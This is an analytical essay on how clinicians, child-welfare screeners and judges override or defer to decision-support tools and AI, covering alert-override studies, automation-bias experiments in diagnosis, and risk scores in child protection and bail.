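More recent studies also record such promises, usually without a similar check. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), a study of a hospital in Medina by Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, again found that "Will monitor as recommended" was the top reason, at 33%. In the blood pressure study, 661 of the 742 overrides (89%) included a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Samal and colleagues take these as a sign that doctors had understood the advice and had good clinical reasons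 to wait. They may be right, but "will review chart" may also have been the quickest honest answer, because the alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart and would not go away without a response. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

The software can check whether a doctor kept a promise such as "will monitor", but it can't check a reason such as "clinical judgement". The same system stores test orders, so it could remind the doctor if two weeks passed without a test order.

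Free-text comments are rare, but they can reveal things that no menu of override reasons anticipates. At Partners HealthCare, the group that ran the Harvard-affiliated system, a student researcher noticed by chance some odd override comments that turned out to describe broken alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. The researchers then reviewed the comments systematically and found malfunctions in 26% of all active rules, a figure that *Cranky comments* describes as a minimum. A simple machine-learning classifier helped to find them, and 17 of its top 20 picks pointed to a real fault. Even a search for irritable words worked well enough for the researchers to recommend it to hospitals with little money.

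### Retiring and retargeting alerts

Comments and override counts are most useful when someone is responsible for acting on them. In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran two three-month rounds of a programme called Clickbusters, which covered many kinds of alerts, including vaccination reminders. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe the programme in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022).

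The organisers first scored each group of alerts for the burden it placed on staff. They added the number of times the alerts fired to ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. The influenza vaccination alerts fired 39,740 times and users overrode 6,681 interruptive alerts, for a score of 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550. An alert for a lung infection in children scored 4,398. The score helped volunteers choose which alerts to examine before any decision about what to do with them.

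Doctors, nurses and pharmacists then volunteered to review individual alerts. Each volunteer found out when and why the alert fired, who accepted it and who did not, and why colleagues had built it. She read a sample of rejected alerts and the comments users had left, and wrote personally to the people who saw the alert most. After checking the clinical evidence, she proposed to switch the alert off, correct its logic, change its timing, or stop showing it to certain users or for certain patients. Clinical leaders discussed the proposal, technicians tested the new version, and the volunteer watched what happened after its release.

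The volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), they switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. The number of alerts fell by about 71,000 a week, or 15%. The announcement calls all 71,000 "interruptive", but the hospital had only about 43,000 interruptive alerts a week to begin with, so at least 28,000 of them must have been alerts that staff could ignore without clicking.

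Volunteers won points and prizes according to their effect on the system, which gave them some reason to cut too much. But the programme's sponsors or clinical committees had to approve changes, and volunteers left more than a third of the alerts unchanged. McCoy and colleagues measured success by the number of alerts, which is a fair measure of nuisance but does not show whether patients were any safer.

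Counting overrides can considerably narrow the search for problem alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic caused nearly half of all overrides. They left out interaction and allergy alerts. The counts did not explain the overrides, so the team asked the staff. One alert fired whenever a doctor opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several others existed to satisfy regulators. Another, about isolating infectious patients, had suddenly become a nuisance although nobody had changed its logic. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert no longer fitted the way staff worked.

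A hospital that removes an alert should also check what doctors do without it. Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two types of alert, one for powerful drugs and one for prescriptions of seven or more drugs, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. The team chose them through a survey and discussion, without using override logs. Afterwards, the share of prescriptions containing powerful drugs gradually fell. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase, although the paper's abstract reports no significant change in prescribing. The second alert may therefore have been limiting these prescriptions, even though doctors disliked it. It mainly warned of lower payments to the hospital, and the team saw no harm to patients from the increase.

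### Predicting the next override

Reviewing alerts one at a time is slow, and a rule that is useless for one patient may be vital for another, so some researchers have trained machine-learning models to suppress alerts case by case. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes models that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and notes that they have proved feasible in single-site studies.

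Such a model predicts whether a doctor will override an alert, not whether she should. Doctors overrode 78.2% of the kidney alerts, so a model that predicted their responses with 100% accuracy would hide 782 of every 1,000 alerts. If Cho and colleagues' sample was typical, about 230 of those overrides were appropriate, and the model would hide some 550 warnings that doctors should have heeded.

If the model predicted overrides perfectly, hiding those 550 warnings would remove only alerts that doctors would have overridden, and doctors might pay more attention to the rest. Even then, some benefit could be lost, because doctors sometimes act on an alert after overriding it, as the blood pressure trial suggests, and they can't act on one they never see. Real models make mistakes and would also hide some alerts that doctors would have obeyed. A model tailored to individuals would hide the most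 alerts from the doctors who override most often, and in the kidney study those doctors were no more reliable than their colleagues.

Hiding an alert also removes the evidence of problems with how doctors respond to it. If doctors keep overriding a good alert, a hospital can reword it, move it to a better moment or talk to the doctors. Once the model has hidden the alert, the log contains no overrides to review, so retraining the model on that log can't correct the mistake of hiding it.

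Other systems are designed to give more relevant alerts. MedAware flags unusual prescriptions, such as those with abnormal doses or drugs that do not match the diagnosis. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026). *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) found that doctors accepted 56.55% of alerts from MedGuard, a similar system. That rate is far higher than for most rule-based systems, but doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the drug.

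A hospital that wants to learn from overrides could have pharmacists judge a sample of them and train the model on those judgments. Such samples are small. Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed 307 of 4.2 million overrides, and only 37 of those concerned new allergies. The hospital could concentrate its reviews on the types of alert where a wrong override does the most harm. It could also keep showing a random few of the alerts the model would hide, and have pharmacists check the charts in those cases to estimate how many useful warnings the model was suppressing.

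## Diagnosis with AI that is sometimes wrong

Reviewers who reread hospital charts to judge whether an alert deserved attention often disagree. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers and deliberately making the tool get some wrong, so they know which verdicts a doctor should have overridden.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last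 ten, they also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra sign that the system had broken down.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half gave an initial answer and rated their confidence in it before the recommendation appeared. The researchers expected this group to catch more of the AI's errors.

### Following a failing tool

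In the first block, participants were right 81.5% of the time, so the AI alone would have done better. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. In the last block, the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they overrode it, which they did 58.3% of the time. They accepted the other 42% of its recommendations, either because the AI swayed them or because they would have made the same mistake alone.

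Six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%). Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. People can evidently reject many recommendations one at a time without concluding that the tool has failed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

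### Why committing first did not help

Commit-first review did not bring the expected improvement in overall accuracy. In the last block the commit-first group did worse, with 52.1% right against 64.6%. A simple comparison based on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that gap, so it may be chance.

Participants' loss of confidence in their first answers helps to explain this. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers did not detectably change over the four blocks. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt their own judgment when they should have doubted the system.

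That doubt was reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. She expects the AI to be right and herself wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and the reverse in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. When they disagree, the odds are six to one in the AI's favour, so she should switch every time. If the AI is really right only 60% of the time, its chance of being right in a disagreement is 27%, and she should keep her own answer. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives her an independent judgment, but it does not tell her how accurate the AI is.

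The last block was also especially hard for physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis. Because the AI was always wrong, it contradicted them when they were right and agreed with them when they were wrong. They got no feedback on the true diagnoses that could have revealed this pattern.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, several of which tested whether the person or the AI should give an assessment first. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for food ingredients with the help of an AI. Those who had to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt and found that they were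 more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before making their own. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's advice first made radiologists and cardiologists more accurate but also more susceptible to wrong advice.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues' result covers three ways of making people think, only one of which was committing to an answer first. Most people could also reason about their task from everyday knowledge. In the heart-sound experiment, 22 of the 48 participants had no professional experience, and a listener who is unsure about a murmur in a short recording has little to reason from except the sound. People need some independent grounds for an answer to defend it. The stated accuracy of 96% may also have mattered, because it gave participants a strong reason to yield. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment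 could also have missed a modest benefit.

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis can do worse when the tool is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors with only conventional resources (75%). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that gave their own first (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored about as well as either group that used it, so being swayed by it usually did no harm.

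The trial also found a flaw in how the commit-first arrangement used the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the commit-first group it received the doctor's diagnoses along with the case, and these apparently influenced its output. In a sample of 29 cases from that group, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A hospital that wants two independent judgments therefore also has to keep the doctor's diagnoses from the AI until it has produced its own.

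### Seven per cent of what?

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main example of automation bias. The 28 experts judged the share of tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart, and saw an AI's estimate only the second time. The AI was a working model that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

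By this measure, 38 of the experts' 67 moves to the AI's side made a right estimate wrong, and the other 29 corrected a wrong one. The experts still became more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true share fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

These results fit together if experts averaged their own opinion with the AI's. In the statistical model, an expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final one, and the AI's had 0.44. Averaging two imperfect estimates tends to reduce error, but it can also move an estimate across a cutoff. An expert who had estimated 20% and saw 40% from the AI would end up near 29%. If the true share was 24%, this would count as automation bias, although the new estimate is only about a point further from the truth than the old one. Most of the 38 cases were probably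 worse than that. They missed the true share by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. The countdown did not make these cases more frequent.

The AI may not have caused all of the 38, or all of the 29 corrections. The experts estimated again after two weeks, and a person who says 24% one day may say 27% on another. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from this variation.

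Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assisted estimates. This rate measures how often bias spoiled a judgment in their experiment. Experts moved to the AI's side 67 times, and 57% of those moves were mistakes, which indicates how far such a move should be trusted. To measure how easily the experts gave way, one would divide the 38 errors by the number of times an expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong, because this kind of error could occur only then. If there were 150 such occasions (an invented number), the experts gave way in 25% of them.

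The choice of denominator matters most when comparing tools. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. In 477 of them, a wrong diagnosis became right, and in 32 a right one became wrong. In 12 of those 32 cases, or 0.2% of the total, the pathologist had adopted a wrong diagnosis from the AI. That looks about thirty times better than 7%. But suppose pathologists in both studies adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis in 25% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. If such cases made up 27% of the total in one study and 1% in the other, the reported rates would be about 7% and 0.25%. A low rate may therefore mean only that the tool was seldom wrong, which is good for patients but is weak evidence of what would happen if the tool failed.

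The numerator can also be chosen in different ways. The final diagnosis matched a wrong one from the AI in 93 of the lung observations, but in 81 of these the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In those 81, the AI did not cause the pathologist's error, but the pathologist did not catch the AI's error either.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

An older and more alarming result is based only on cases where the suggested verdict was wrong. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

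| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. According to Romeo and Conti, the less experienced radiologists more often accepted ratings that were too high, but all groups were about equally likely to accept ratings that were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake in cancer screening.

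The drop of up to 60 points overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. The left-hand column shows accuracy with correct suggestions, which may have been higher than the radiologists would have achieved alone, and the right-hand column includes mistakes they would have made anyway. Inexperienced readers misread 80.2% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, or 9.6 on average, which is about 24% of all 40 later mammograms. If the tool were wrong in only 1% of cases, equally suggestible readers would make such errors in 0.8% of cases.

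### A second look in breast screening

Disagreement between a doctor and an AI can also serve as a safety check if the doctor decides first and the AI alerts them only to disagreements that matter. PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast-screening programme, used this arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

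In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for further tests. The AI scored every examination in the background, and the most suspicious ones, about 1.5%, qualified for the "safety net". A radiologist using the AI's software first read these images without any marks. The software alerted her only if she called them normal. It then marked the suspicious region and prompted her to look again, and she could accept or reject the suggestion.

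| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI's software | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for a prompt | 3,959 |
| Prompt appeared, because the radiologist had called the images normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, and about one prompt in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. There was one prompt for every 117 women, whereas the emergency department in Seoul had one alert for every ten drug orders. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a prompt, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified.

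Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist read the same images and may have found some of the cancers without a prompt. It is also hard to say how much each discovery helped, because 61 of the 204 cancers were an early form confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. This form made up 30% of the cancers found after a prompt and 20% of all cancers in the AI group.

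The study shows how many disagreements ended in a diagnosis, but not yet how many of the other 1,156 prompts the radiologists were wrong to reject. Some of the women in those cases may have had cancers that will appear in the two to three years after screening, and the researchers plan to check.

In the wider comparison, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI's software, and some used it mainly for images that the AI had already tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The figures on prompts do not depend on the adjustment because they are raw counts.

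The "normal" tag is the less cautious half of the system because radiologists could see the AI's verdict in their list of cases before they opened the images. The tag covered 57% of examinations, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had judged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce such a gap if radiologists looked less carefully at tagged images. The gap could also arise because radiologists who noticed something odd in a tagged examination could switch to the other viewer, which made discussion with colleagues easier. Chance is another possible explanation, since the numbers of cancers are small. Tagged examinations would still be worth following up as closely as rejected prompts,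 because a radiologist who is wrongly reassured by the tag doesn't record a disagreement that can be studied.

### How general is automation bias?

Researchers have found automation bias in many fields. The 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review had 19,774 participants and covered defence, finance, recruitment and public administration as well as medicine. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the controlled experiments in medical imaging come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that nobody has yet given deliberately wrong suggestions to people performing ultrasound scans.

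Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for a pattern in the conflicting results and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies with bias recruited online crowd workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave specialists work that was not their own, such as labelling medical articles. Three tested specialists on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. This breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias, not nine, so the counts are approximate. All four studies without bias also tested specialists on their own kind of task. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in experiments comes from participants who have no reason to check carefully.

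In a newer study of nearly 800 people, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI explained its diagnoses of skin conditions in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians did not show this pattern.

But the wrong suggestions strongly affected the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who were working in their own specialty. Many of the doctors in a 2018 experiment by Bond and colleagues were also specialists. They read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with automated diagnoses, half of which were wrong. Romeo and Conti report that when the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among the 15 cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other 15 doctors. Specialist knowledge seems to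 reduce the bias but still leave a substantial one. A motive to check may reduce it further, but experiments with no patient at risk are poorly suited to measuring that, even with specialists, because doctors in a clinic have more reason to be careful and usually have less time.

Three of the studies that Romeo and Conti review dispute automation bias as the explanation. In one, 124 police officers assessed descriptions of crimes with the help of recommendations. They tended to accept advice that matched their own judgment and distrust advice that did not, which is confirmation bias. Such an officer would be hard to sway with a recommendation that contradicted their judgment, whether it was right or wrong. Automation bias and confirmation bias can coexist. In the lung pathology trial, the 81 shared errors far outnumbered the 12 cases in which a pathologist adopted the AI's mistake, so even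 eliminating automation bias would have removed only a small part of the wrong diagnoses on which the AI and the pathologist agreed.

### Which remedies have support

In Romeo and Conti's review, explanations often raised trust in the AI without helping people to spot its mistakes. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced an AI, improved 92 radiologists' readings only when the AI was right. Offering several types of explanation did not help, and neither did feedback meant to adjust people's trust.

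Measures that get people to check the AI's suggestions have better support, though much of it comes from single experiments. They include the designs that made Buçinca and colleagues' participants think before accepting a suggestion. In an experiment on selecting job candidates, people who knew the AI might make mistakes examined its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Reminding people of their responsibility had no significant effect. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

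More time seems to help people depart from a tool's suggestion, and training in the subject may protect them better than training in AI. In an experiment with 9,000 people on identifying aircraft, those with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most relied on it most appropriately. A short course in AI could conceivably move staff from knowing little to the moderate level at which people rely on it too much. Users' preferences are also a poor guide to what works, since participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study preferred simple explanations to the designs that protected them from over-reliance.

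The heart-sound participants would not have learned from any of these measures that the AI was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such a failure because they can watch many cases at once. Commit-first review did not protect the individual physician, but it could supply the data needed to detect it. If, as before, a physician is right 80% of the time and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers, they will disagree on 26% of recordings when the AI is right 90% of the time and on 44% when it is right only 60% of the time. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which a busy physician could easily attribute to chance. Across 24 physicians with ten recordings each, the total would rise from about 62 to about 106.

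A hospital that stored the first answers could see a jump like that within a day. The AI might have got worse, the patients might have changed, or the physicians might be tired, so the hospital could pull out the disputed recordings and ask a cardiologist to listen to them without the AI.

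## Risk scores in child protection and bail: overrides checked against outcomes

In child protection and bail, overrides can be checked against later events, without relying on an expert's opinion. The check is incomplete because the decision itself often determines which events anyone can observe. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a tool for screening reports about children sometimes displayed the wrong score during its first year and a half of use. Researchers later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, with the staff's decisions and with what happened to the children.

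### The score and the default

State law requires an investigation when a call to the county's hotline about a child makes an allegation that amounts to abuse. The other calls, about 85% of the total, are mostly about neglect, and a screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate them ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). An investigation can bring a family help, but it is intrusive and can end with the child in foster care.

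Staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in making these decisions since August 2016. It calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using county records on everyone in the household, such as earlier reports, jail stays and mental health treatment. The first version used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a new report if it did not. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children, without a rationale or cited evidence.

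If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe a similar rule in later versions, which replace the number with a "High Risk Protocol" notice. Another notice recommends screening out some low-scoring calls, but staff can ignore it without approval. Staff can therefore override the tool more easily to start an investigation than to avoid one. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children who had the high-risk flag.

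### When the scores were wrong

The fault lay mainly in the database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. Some returned zero whatever the records contained, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and found that most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Caseworkers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the under-scored group and for 15% of the others. The caseworkers did not see the score, so their decisions are some evidence that the staff were right.

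Staff could depart from a score without knowing it was wrong, because they had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which were intact. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that this might also have discouraged them from opening the records. Staff seem to have corrected the scores case by case without realising that the tool was faulty, much as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did. The county might have noticed the fault sooner if it had monitored overrides. Staff screened in about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, which would have been a good reason to review some of those files.

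The fault mattered mainly for families with a history it could erase, so under-scored families tended to have longer records than other families with the same displayed score, and staff could see those records. The comparison shows that staff did not rely on the score alone, but not that they would catch an error in the records themselves, which would distort both their judgment and the score.

There is less evidence about scores that were too high. In the 2020 study, staff screened in 66% of all calls that displayed the high-risk flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a revision of that study with reworked data, counts only 41 mistaken flags. If the 57% is based on about that many calls, its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

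The revision also compares mistaken flags with calls that rightly had no flag. Staff seem to have been more likely to investigate when they saw a mistaken flag (p = 0.02, not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01), and caseworkers seem to have been less likely to find that those families needed services. Staff may have partly resisted mistaken flags but still investigated families they would otherwise have left alone. If so, the approval rule, meant to prevent bad overrides, also prevented some good ones.

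### Did staff narrow the racial gap, or did the tool?

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but over half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with an investigation for every score of 15 or more. The county has never used it that way. Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, ran the numbers again:

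| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The corrected data weaken this comparison in one respect. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because following the tool alone would lead to investigations of about as many children as staff investigated. In the corrected data, it would lead to investigations of 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%, so the last two rows also differ in strictness. Fogliato and colleagues keep the number of investigations equal and still find a wider gap for the tool alone, at 15 points against 9, so the finding holds, although the size of the difference depends on the method.

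In the first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than staff using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the second it was right less often (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Staff mostly explained their overrides by pointing to information the score left out. One caseworker complained that the score ignored the allegation, even if the report was that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Another saw a score of 20 for a family whose child was already in custody, and thought an investigation would be pointless. Many believed the tool over-scored families who used public services, because those families leave more records. Five caseworkers said they adjusted for biased reporting of Black families.

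Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar explanations in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they blamed the algorithm's emphasis on history and its lack of context, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. Those complaints may well be correct, but they fit almost any disagreement, so they are weak evidence that a particular override was right.

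Rittenhouse and colleagues object that a tool without staff is purely theoretical, and that the relevant comparison is with the staff's decisions before the tool arrived. Two of the three disclose that they built the tool. Using calls from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that it narrowed the gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from 10.9. The effect was largest, at 6.0 points, among high-scoring calls, where the default is usually to investigate. The overall gap partly widened in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring calls lasted. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on the gap, and the study in the table above found very little. Both of those studies start in 2015, so they leave out the earlier years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

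Both sides could be right, because they are making different comparisons, but they reach opposite conclusions about discretion. Cheng and colleagues argue that staff narrowed the tool's gap by departing from its scores, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit a default that made departing harder with narrowing the gap that staff had produced on their own.

The danger children face may differ between groups, so a narrower gap is not necessarily better for them. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also counted apparent mistakes. The share of calls that staff screened out but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. The share that led to an investigation that did not confirm any allegation fell by 18% in both groups.

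Foster care placement is a doubtful measure of harm, however, because it depends partly on the county's own decisions. Injuries are a better measure because hospitals treat injured children whatever a screener decides. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomized field experiment elsewhere, found that access to a risk score narrowed racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children. An earlier version, cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that access also reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries.

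The Allegheny tool is still in use but remains controversial. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as supporting professional judgment, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) reported a workload of more than 80 screening decisions a day. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) said the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Oregon has stopped using a similar algorithm and California dropped plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity.

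### How judges depart from a bail recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the accused until trial on a promise to return, or may require cash bail, which keeps people who cannot pay in jail. Many states use algorithms to predict misconduct before trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Courts often pair the prediction with a recommendation that the judge is free to reject.

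Recommendations themselves affect what judges decide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the risk a judge takes in making a decision, since a judge who follows one can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

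Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Whether a judge overrides a recommendation therefore sometimes depends more on the judge's situation than on the defendant's.

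Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The paper presents some suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

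### The outcome nobody sees

A judge cannot easily find out which group she belongs to. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and Judge Reed releases 800 and jails 200. Of the 800, 80 miss their court date. Nobody learns how many of the 200 would have missed theirs. An override was right if the defendant would have missed court, so her records are consistent with an override precision anywhere from 0% to 100%.

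Overriding a tool to release someone leaves better evidence than overriding it to detain them, because the court finds out whether the released person returns. The mistakes that come to light are therefore lenient ones, which gives a judge facing an election a reason to be strict. Allegheny's screeners got even less feedback. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they heard what happened to families they had screened in or out only in rare cases of a death or near-death.

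Assigning cases randomly recovers part of the missing information. Suppose Judge Cole gets another 1,000 defendants for whom the tool recommends release. He releases all of them, and 150 miss court. Because the cases were assigned randomly, the two groups differ only by chance, so about 150 of Reed's defendants would also have missed court if she had released everyone. She saw 80 do so. The other 70 or so must be among the 200 she jailed, so her override precision is about 35%.

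Reed did better than chance, since 200 defendants picked at random would have included only about 30 who missed court. The tool is a harder standard to beat. Because Cole released everyone, his court's records show how many of the 200 defendants with the highest scores, the ones the tool would have picked, missed court. The tool would have chosen better than Reed if 80 of them did, and worse if 60 did.

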